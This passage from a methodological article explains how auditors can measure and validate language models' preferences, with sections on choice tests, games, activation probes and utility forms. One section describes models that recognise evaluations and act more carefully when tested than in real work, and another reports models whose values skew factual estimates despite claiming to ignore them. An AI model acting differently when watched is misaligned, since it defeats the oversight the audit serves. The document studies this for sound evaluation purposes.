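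The effects on accuracy were small. One model answered 88.9% of the reading questions correctly for its least preferred recipients and 89.5% for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 answers in 9,427. On the longer tasks, Slama and colleagues tested only ten recipients per model, with five attempts per task for each recipient, so they could have missed effects this small.

They suggest that training models to be helpful may make them work equally hard no matter who benefits, which would also fit the results for writing. Preferences would then show mainly in answers to open-ended requests, such as requests for advice.

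Some evidence goes against this explanation. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. The choices of GPT, Gemini and some Claude models still correlated with ratings the models gave in separate conversations. Some models continued to favour certain activities even when given a clock reading they could have used to choose randomly. For Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest reasoning setting, ratings of how good each activity would be for the user explained the choices better than its own preferences did.

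In an exploratory experiment, Betley and colleagues told models to send bitcoin to a named recipient with a tool that always failed, and counted the attempts. Models tried more often for recipients they had rated highly, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With only about 15 recipients, a correlation must reach roughly 0.5 to be significant at the 5% level, so only Claude's result is clear. That result suggests that preferences can affect persistence even where they do not affect writing quality.

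### From choice tests to games

Measured preferences can also change when several aims compete in a game. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They gave the models 15 choice tests, ten of them established tests from research on people. The models also played three games of up to five rounds with a scripted partner, whose rule the prompt disclosed. Apart from a constant scale, the fitted utility function was

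*U* = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)*X* + θ_a*Y*] − θ_eq|*X* − *Y*| + θ_env*E*.

Here *X* is the model's own payoff, *Y* is the partner's and *E* is the effect on the environment. The weight θ_a measures altruism. At 0, the first term includes only the model's own payoff, and at 0.5 it weights both payoffs equally.

One of the games asks each player how many of ten tokens to contribute to a common project. Suppose each contributed token returns 0.4 to the contributor, a net loss of 0.6, and gives 0.8 to the partner. If inequality and the environment have no weight, a model with θ_a = 0.5 should contribute, because 0.5 × 0.8 is more than 0.5 × 0.6, while a model with θ_a = 0 should keep the token.

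A low contribution can also result from poor planning. Abels and colleagues therefore estimated the preferences together with five features of the decision process:

- how closely choices follow the calculated values;
- how heavily the model discounts later rounds;
- how often it looks only one step ahead;
- how strongly it tends to repeat its last action;
- how often it chooses at random.

They acknowledge that this does not guarantee a unique separation of preferences from decision-making.

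When the models had no instructions about what to value, the choice tests and the games gave different weights. In the choice tests, all three models weighted their partner's payoff about as much as their own and gave the environment a high weight. In every game, the weight on the partner's payoff was close to zero and the weight on the environment was lower. Poor planning cannot explain the whole difference, because even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, the models took more for themselves than the function fitted to the choice tests predicted.

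Abels and colleagues gave language models personas with known priorities, such as caring only about the environment. They fitted a model to the choices made in one game, then transferred the fitted preferences and decision features to another game without refitting. In most cases, the transferred model predicted the chosen action at least as accurately as an agent that knew the persona's intended priorities and played almost perfectly.

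However, the fitted weights varied across games. For personas told to care only about the environment, the average environmental weight was 0.88 in the contribution game and 0.99 in a game about avoiding a shared loss, but only 0.42 in a game about using a shared resource.

Fitted weights can differ even when the model's preferences are the same, because the assumed form may be wrong. Suppose a model values its own tokens at face value and *E* units of environmental benefit at 4√*E* tokens. Four units are then worth 8 tokens, or 2 per unit, and 64 units are worth 32 tokens, or 0.5 per unit. An auditor who assumes a constant value per unit would find an environmental weight four times as high from choices involving 4 units as from choices involving 64.

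### Looking for preferences inside the network

An auditor could trust predictions about new situations more after finding what produces the choices inside the network. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* describes an attempt to do this with Gemma-3-27B. The researchers gave the model pairs of tasks, and it chose one from each pair and began to complete it. They used these choices to fit Thurstone utilities for 10,000 tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict a task's utility from the network's activations when it read that task alone. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.86.

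A high correlation does not show that the probe detects liking. Gemma strongly prefers maths problems, so a probe that only detected maths would also predict many of its choices. The researchers tried several ways to distinguish detecting liking from detecting maths.

They trained the probe on 11 topics and tested it on a twelfth. The correlation fell only slightly, to 0.82. A probe on the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, reached 0.63. Predictions from a separate model's encoding of the task's text reached 0.35, so the subject of a task explains only part of the result.

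They then changed what the model liked while keeping the tasks the same. For a maths problem about cheese, one system prompt said the model loved cheese and found maths tedious, and another said the reverse. A probe that only detected maths would give the problem the same score under both prompts. In tests with such opposing prompts, changes in the probe's score correlated at 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

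The probe did less well when the model played characters with very different values. For a character who loved beauty and hated maths, the correlation was 0.73. For a sadist whose favourite tasks were harmful requests, it was −0.16. One explanation is that the probe partly detects whether a task is harmless. The model usually prefers harmless tasks, but not when it plays the sadist. A probe trained on a villain's choices predicted the sadist's preferences much better, with a correlation of 0.68.

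The probe is a weighted sum of activations, but this is no evidence that the model's values are additive, because the activations may already reflect interactions between a task's attributes. For example, a single activation could be high only when a task is both short and about maths.

A probe can also detect information that the network does not use to choose. To test whether the network used this information, the researchers changed the activations directly, a method called *steering*. While the model read two tasks, they added the probe's direction to the activations for task A and subtracted it from those for task B. This changed the probability of choosing A by about 17% on pairs where the model had no strong preference. Random directions had an average effect close to zero, so a general disturbance to the network does not explain the result.

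Steering therefore gives evidence that the probe's direction affects choices, though only modestly and on borderline pairs. It does not show that the direction represents liking, because making a task seem more harmless could have the same effect. The researchers also steered the model's ratings of tasks and its answers to open questions such as "how do you feel?", where they found no strong effect. They did not test whether steering makes the model do a task better, so the results do not conflict with the finding that preferred outcomes did not improve writing.

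### When a model recognises the test

A model may also answer differently because it detects that someone is testing it. Few ordinary users ask which of two states of the world a model would prefer. Slama and colleagues acknowledge that their models may have identified the prompts as research. They cite a 2025 report by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often detect when it was in an alignment evaluation.

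Suppose the release assistant chooses the careful route 90% of the time when it classifies a task as a test, and 30% of the time otherwise. It classifies 90% of the auditor's questions as tests, but only 20% of its real work.

| Setting | Probability of choosing the careful route |
|---|---|
| Auditor's questions | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84 |
| Real work | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 |

The auditor would conclude that the assistant prefers the careful route, even though the assistant usually takes the fast one at work. Held-out accuracy would not reveal the error, because the held-out questions also look like tests. The answers could even satisfy transitivity and double cancellation, since an assistant can follow a consistent set of values that it shows only in tests.

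Recognising a test does not always stop a model's own values from affecting its answers. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues asked models to estimate the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that the estimate would settle a bet and decide whether a good or a bad cause received a donation. In one run, an estimate above 40 million would benefit the bad cause. According to a summary of its reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 described this as an attempt to manipulate its answer and resolved to ignore it. Its estimate then fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and 36 million.

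Betley and colleagues swapped which side of the threshold helped the good cause and compared the estimates, so they did not have to rely on the model's account of its reasoning. Most models gave different estimates in the two versions. Suspecting a test would not by itself produce this difference, because both versions look equally like a test.

Finding no difference is weaker evidence. A model that suspects it is being tested may write equally well for every outcome because it expects someone to check for favouritism, even if it would favour some outcomes in real work. The model's chain of reasoning might reveal this suspicion, but Slama and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum, and most of the writing experiments used none.

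## Which checks to run first, and what to do when a form fails

The tests in the earlier sections take very different amounts of effort, and the results of some mean little until others have passed. No study appears to have compared the order proposed here with another, so the case for it rests on argument, but parts of it have precedents. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tests six conditions on choices before it estimates any attitude to risk. Ford and colleagues designed their audit to run before anyone fits a utility function, and they recommend repeating it for each new application with that application's items.

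### Seven checks in order

1. *Use and scale.* Decide what the function is for, which scale that use needs, and how large an error is acceptable.
2. *Repeatability.* Ask the same questions again with the options swapped and the wording changed.
3. *Consistency.* Look for cycles and, if distances matter, for choice frequencies that no set of distances can produce.
4. *Identifiability for the use.* Find out whether functions that fit the answers equally well would lead to different decisions.
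5. *Form.* Look for choices that refute the additive form.
6. *Cost of misfit.* If the form fails, work out how its errors would affect the decisions.
7. *Prediction in the setting of use.* Compare the function's predictions with what the system does there.

The first step is to settle what the function will be used for, because that determines what counts as a failure. A product of positive factors ranks sure outcomes as well as a sum does, but Bouyssou and Pirlot point out in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* that the two are no longer interchangeable once the numbers have to reflect differences in preference or give expected utilities. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) reports that some published papers justify an additive function by independence conditions alone, without the assumptions about strength of preference. Those conditions can support an additive function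 that gives the right order, but they don't show that a difference twice as large reflects a preference twice as strong.

The auditor has to check repeatability before testing any form. A habit of picking the first plan can produce a false violation of double cancellation or hide a real one (see the section on noisy choosers). For example, if being listed first adds 1.5 to a plan's log odds of being chosen, a plan that trails by 1.0 in the conclusion can appear to lead by 0.5. Until the auditor has accounted for option order, neither a pass nor a failure is evidence about the form.

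The consistency check depends on whether the auditor needs an order or distances. An order requires only that the majority choices contain no cycles. Distances also require strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if *x* beats *y* 80% of the time and *y* beats *z* 70% of the time, *x* must beat *z* at least 80% of the time. This condition holds whenever each option has one fixed score and the noise has the same distribution for all options. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations in every model and dataset it tested, even after controlling for prompts, option order and labels. A fit with a separate noise level for each outcome, like that of Mazeika and colleagues, can accommodate some of these violations. A model that fails the condition may still have a usable order, but the auditor should not rely on distances from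 an equal-noise fit.

Even when an additive form is correct, the data may not identify its values, as an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot shows. Someone compares five rods singly and in a few pairs laid end to end. Lengths of 14, 15, 20, 21 and 28 fit every comparison, and so do 14, 16, 17, 18 and 29. Under the first set, the second and third rods together are exactly as long as the first and fourth (35 each). Under the second set they are longer, by 33 to 32. Lengths are additive, but these data don't determine how the two pairs compare, so the pairs have to be measured against each other directly.

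When a form fails a test, we still need to judge how much the failure matters. With enough answers, a test will detect even a negligible disagreement, so Ford and colleagues report the size of the errors separately from the evidence that they exist.

Prediction in the setting of use comes last because it requires real decisions, which are usually scarce. A failure there could also have any of the earlier causes, so it is easier to trace once the auditor has excluded most of them. No earlier check can replace it. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, for example, the utilities predicted held-out choices very well but did not predict how well the models wrote.

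### Choosing questions that separate two forms

Suppose the release assistant scores coverage of 60%, 80% and 95% as 0, 4 and 9, and delays of ten, five and two days as 4, 11 and 18. It values a plan by adding the two scores and then adding the lower one again, as in the earlier example of tests and documentation. This weak-spot rule produces the ranking of nine plans from the earlier section, where an additive function could match at most 35 of the 36 choices. The table gives the assistant's value for each plan, followed by the value under the closest additive function (fitted by least squares).

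| | 10 days | 5 days | 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% coverage | 4 / 2.9 | 11 / 11.6 | 18 / 18.6 |
| 80% coverage | 12 / 10.9 | 19 / 19.6 | 26 / 26.6 |
| 95% coverage | 17 / 19.2 | 29 / 27.9 | 36 / 34.9 |

The additive function explains 98.6% of the variation in the assistant's values, even though the form is wrong. A high percentage, such as the 73% for the moral profiles, is therefore weak evidence for an additive form over other forms.

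A better approach is to name a rival form and look for questions on which the two forms must predict different answers. A single question is not enough, because a different additive function might predict its answer correctly. The questions have to make up a balanced list, like the three choices in a test of double cancellation, so that if the rival form is true, every additive function predicts at least one answer incorrectly.

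The auditor can also use the rival to find a list with clear choices. Under the weak-spot rule, the three contradictory choices in the grid have leads of 1, 3 and 1. Suppose these leads are in log odds and the scores change evenly between the tested levels. Replacing 95% coverage with 94%, and five days with five and a half, changes the leads to 1.7, 1.6 and 1.3. The closest choice then needs about 24 answers instead of 41, by the formula in the section on noisy choosers.

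Researchers have disagreed about whether such direct tests work better than fitting several forms and comparing them. Krantz and Tversky held that direct tests are generally more powerful. Emery and Barron (1979), in *Axiomatic and Numerical Conjoint Measurement*, simulated data from known forms with three attributes and found the opposite. The fitted forms' predictive accuracy was a better guide to the true form than the measure of fit that the methods minimised. *Conjoint Analysis* reports an experiment in which direct tests and goodness of fit gave several conflicting diagnoses, and recommends using both. An auditor can do both by testing the additive form on a balanced list, then comparing its predictions with its rival's on new questions where they differ. Neither study involved language models, so how well this works for them is unknown.

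The same approach can separate rival explanations of what someone values. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) showed nine language models examples of a user's choices in which a value, such as avoiding harm, always went with a surface feature, such as formal language. They then paired the value with the opposite feature and asked the models what the user would choose. On average, the models predicted the choice that fitted the value only 30% of the time. More of the original examples could not have revealed this, because both explanations predict the same choices in them. The auditor's first three release plans had the same defect, since higher coverage always came with a longer delay, and the nine-plan grid removes it.

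### Using a form that the choices refute

A team may have good reason to keep a refuted form. More flexible forms need more data and can fit noise when data is scarce. Emery and Barron found that the additive model was the most robust of those they fitted. If the team only wants a summary of how the assistant usually chooses, a function that explains 98.6% of the variation may be enough.

Optimising the function is riskier. Suppose the team has five plans available this month and a planning tool picks the one with the highest additive score. As before, the scores and values change evenly between tested levels.

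| Plan | Additive score | Assistant's value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% in ten days | 19.2 | 17.0 | +2.2 |
| 85% in seven days | 18.9 | 19.5 | −0.7 |
| 78% in five days | 18.8 | 18.2 | +0.6 |
| 60% in two days | 18.6 | 18.0 | +0.6 |
| 70% in four days | 17.9 | 17.3 | +0.6 |

The tool picks the plan that the assistant likes least, although the function orders the other four correctly. All five plans lie within the tested range, so the error is not due to extrapolation.

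Such errors are likely for two reasons. First, the plans a team seriously considers are usually trade-offs, since nobody proposes a plan that is worse on everything. Their scores are therefore close, and small errors decide which comes first. Second, a search for the highest score tends to pick plans that the function scores too high. The additive function is off by about 1 on average across the nine values in the grid, but it scores the plan it picks 2.2 too high.

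In *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) uses geometry to explain the earlier example of a system that gets stuck on a means to its goal. Each policy spends some share of its time in each of three states, and the possible shares form a triangle. The policy with the highest average reward lies at a corner. Because the system can only rarely visit the most rewarding state, the triangle is nearly flat, so a small error in the reward function can move the optimum from the best corner to the worst and cause a large loss.

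Asking the assistant to compare the winning plan directly with each of the other four would expose the mistake. At 40 answers per pair, this takes 160 answers. This remedy suits a short list of candidates, but if the tool searches thousands of plans, it may just pick another overrated plan after the first is corrected. Van Roy recommends continuing to learn about the reward while the system acts, and asking for confirmation before doing anything that could cause great damage.

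On balance, an auditor can still use a refuted additive form to describe a system's choices, provided they report where it fails. They should not use it to direct a search unless someone checks the results against the system's own choices.

### Repairs and what they cost

Before adopting a more complex form, the auditor should check that the additive form itself has failed, not just a narrow version of it. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe someone who prefers three pairs of trousers to three jackets, but three of each to six pairs of trousers. No fixed value per garment explains both choices, but an additive form can if the fourth pair of trousers is worth less than the first.

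If no additive function fits, the auditor has several options. The table shows how much each requires for plans with five attributes and four levels per attribute.

| Option | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|
| Additive form, for comparison | 15 |
| Interaction between one pair of attributes | 24 |
| Interactions between all pairs | 105 |
| Multiplicative form | 16 |
| Choquet integral with pairwise interactions | 15 weights, plus a score for each of the 20 levels |
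| Redefined attributes | 15, all from new questions |
| Narrower range of plans | 15 or fewer |
| Order only | None, but each plan needs its own comparisons |

*Interaction terms.* An interaction between two four-level attributes adds 3 × 3 = 9 numbers to estimate, so the total stays small if only a few attributes interact. *Graphical models for preference and utility* (Bacchus, 2013) shows that a graph can represent exactly which attributes are additive once the others are held fixed. The auditor can connect attributes that interact, such as delay and coverage, in the graph and give the rest separate terms.

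One possible repair is *a multiplicative form*, such as [(1 + *kv*₁)(1 + *kv*₂)… − 1]/*k*, which approaches the additive form as *k* approaches zero. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derives forms that include the additive one as a special case and discusses using them as approximations when their assumptions fail. A multiplicative form cannot fix a violation of double cancellation if all its factors are positive. It can help when the additive form has failed on gambles, or when one attribute can make a plan worthless.

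*UtilityMax Prompting* (Marom, 2026) suggests identifying such an attribute by asking whether an option that fails completely on one condition but does well on all the others could still be chosen. If it couldn't, the condition is a gate and should multiply the rest; otherwise, it should be one term in a sum. Marom devised the question for people writing prompts, but an auditor can put it to the assistant as a choice. The release assistant prefers 60% coverage in two days to 95% in ten, so 60% coverage does not disqualify a plan, though coverage near zero still might.

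The full Choquet integral needs a weight for every group of attributes, which is 32 weights for five attributes. Allowing only pairwise interactions reduces this to (*n*² + *n*)/2 weights for *n* attributes, as *RIGA* (2023) notes, or from 32 to 15 for five attributes. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) reports that this version is still flexible enough to generalise well. *Machine Learning with the Sugeno Integral* (2020) warns that the full version can overfit, and says that interactions among two or three attributes are typically enough. Scoring the levels is harder. If the auditor already knows the scores, each choice gives a linear inequality in the weights. According to *Choquet integral in decision analysis* (2016), estimating the scores and the weights together is a difficult non-convex problem, so a search can settle on a solution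 that is not the best.

The team can keep the additive form by applying it to a narrower range of plans. Timonin notes that the Choquet integral reduces to a weighted sum wherever the attributes' scores keep the same order. In every plan of up to six days, the release assistant's score for coverage is lower than its score for speed, so the value is always twice the coverage score plus the speed score. The additive form is exact for these plans, but the team gives up predictions about slower ones.

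Keeney's (1981) *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives* suggests finding out why preferences for one attribute depend on another, then redefining the attributes by splitting or transforming them to reduce the dependence. If the assistant cares less about speed when coverage is low because early users would meet more bugs, the auditor could replace coverage with the expected number of bugs that users meet. The auditor could not reuse earlier answers, because they concern different attributes.

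Ranking a shortlist of 20 plans takes at most 190 pairwise comparisons and requires no assumption about the form of the value function. But it gives only the order of the plans, so it doesn't show how much extra delay a given gain in coverage is worth.

### One audit from start to finish

The following audit is invented. The assistant follows the weak-spot rule, which the auditor does not know, and gives a bonus of 1.5 in log odds to whichever plan comes first. The team wants a planning tool that searches plans with delays of two to ten days and coverage of 60 to 95%, and then proposes the one the assistant would favour. The tool only has to rank sure outcomes. The team will reject the tool if the assistant prefers another available plan to the proposed one in more than 60% of answers, or if the function predicts fewer than 27 of 30 real decisions.

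| Check | Questions | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use and scale | None | An order is enough | Continue |
| Repeatability | The 9 trade-off pairs in both orders and five wordings, 20 answers each (1,800) | Listing order reverses 3 pairs. With the orders averaged, four wordings agree on every winner, and the fifth reverses 4 pairs | Use both orders and drop the fifth wording |
| Consistency | The other 27 pairs in both orders and four wordings (216) | No cycles in 84 triples | Continue |
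| Identifiability | 80% against 95% coverage, with equal delays and equal expected bugs (80) | 95% coverage wins 42 times | Continue, but only for projects where coverage predicts bugs in the usual way |
| Form | Three diagnostic choices, 60 answers each (180) | 46, 44 and 43 answers in the direction of a violation | Reject the additive form for the full range |
| Cost of misfit | The tool's proposal against 85% in seven days (40) | The assistant prefers the other plan 35 times | Limit the tool to six days |
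| Form, again | Three new choices within six days, 60 answers each (180) | Double cancellation holds | Continue |
| Prediction in use | 30 real decisions | 22 correct predictions | Stop |

The identifiability check matters because the tool will also be used on other projects. When the auditor states that both plans will have equally many bugs, coverage hardly affects which plan the assistant prefers, so the assistant seems to value coverage as a means of avoiding bugs. A value function based on coverage would mislead the tool on a project where the tests miss the serious bugs.

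To test the form, the auditor collects new answers using the improved list with 94% coverage and five and a half days. The bias towards the first plan pulls the pooled frequencies towards one half, so the auditor asks for 60 answers per choice instead of 24. If the assistant were indifferent, a count of 37 or more out of 60 would occur less than 5% of the time. All three counts are above 37.

The next check uses the plan with 95% coverage in ten days as its proposal, which the additive function overrates. The second test of form uses coverage of 60, 73 and 85% and delays of two, four and six days. The auditor chooses the six-day limit because additivity should hold there under the weak-spot rule, the named rival. A single pass is weak evidence, and the auditor would want more lists before relying on rates of exchange.

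The audit fails at the last check. Seven of the eight wrong predictions concern releases that a customer is waiting for, a detail missing from the standard questions. The fifth wording had described the release as "eagerly awaited", but the auditor had treated its effect as a fault in the wording, when it was evidence of a missing attribute. The team does not give the function to the tool. The auditor adds an attribute for waiting customers and resumes at the consistency check, because the new attribute creates new pairs.

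By then the auditor has collected 2,496 answers, when thirty real decisions at the start would have revealed the problem. Where real decisions are easy to collect, the auditor should therefore run a small pilot in the setting of use before the repeatability check. The other checks would still be needed. The errors in this example had an obvious pattern, but eight scattered errors could have come from option order, the wrong form or chance, and thirty decisions would be too few to tell which.
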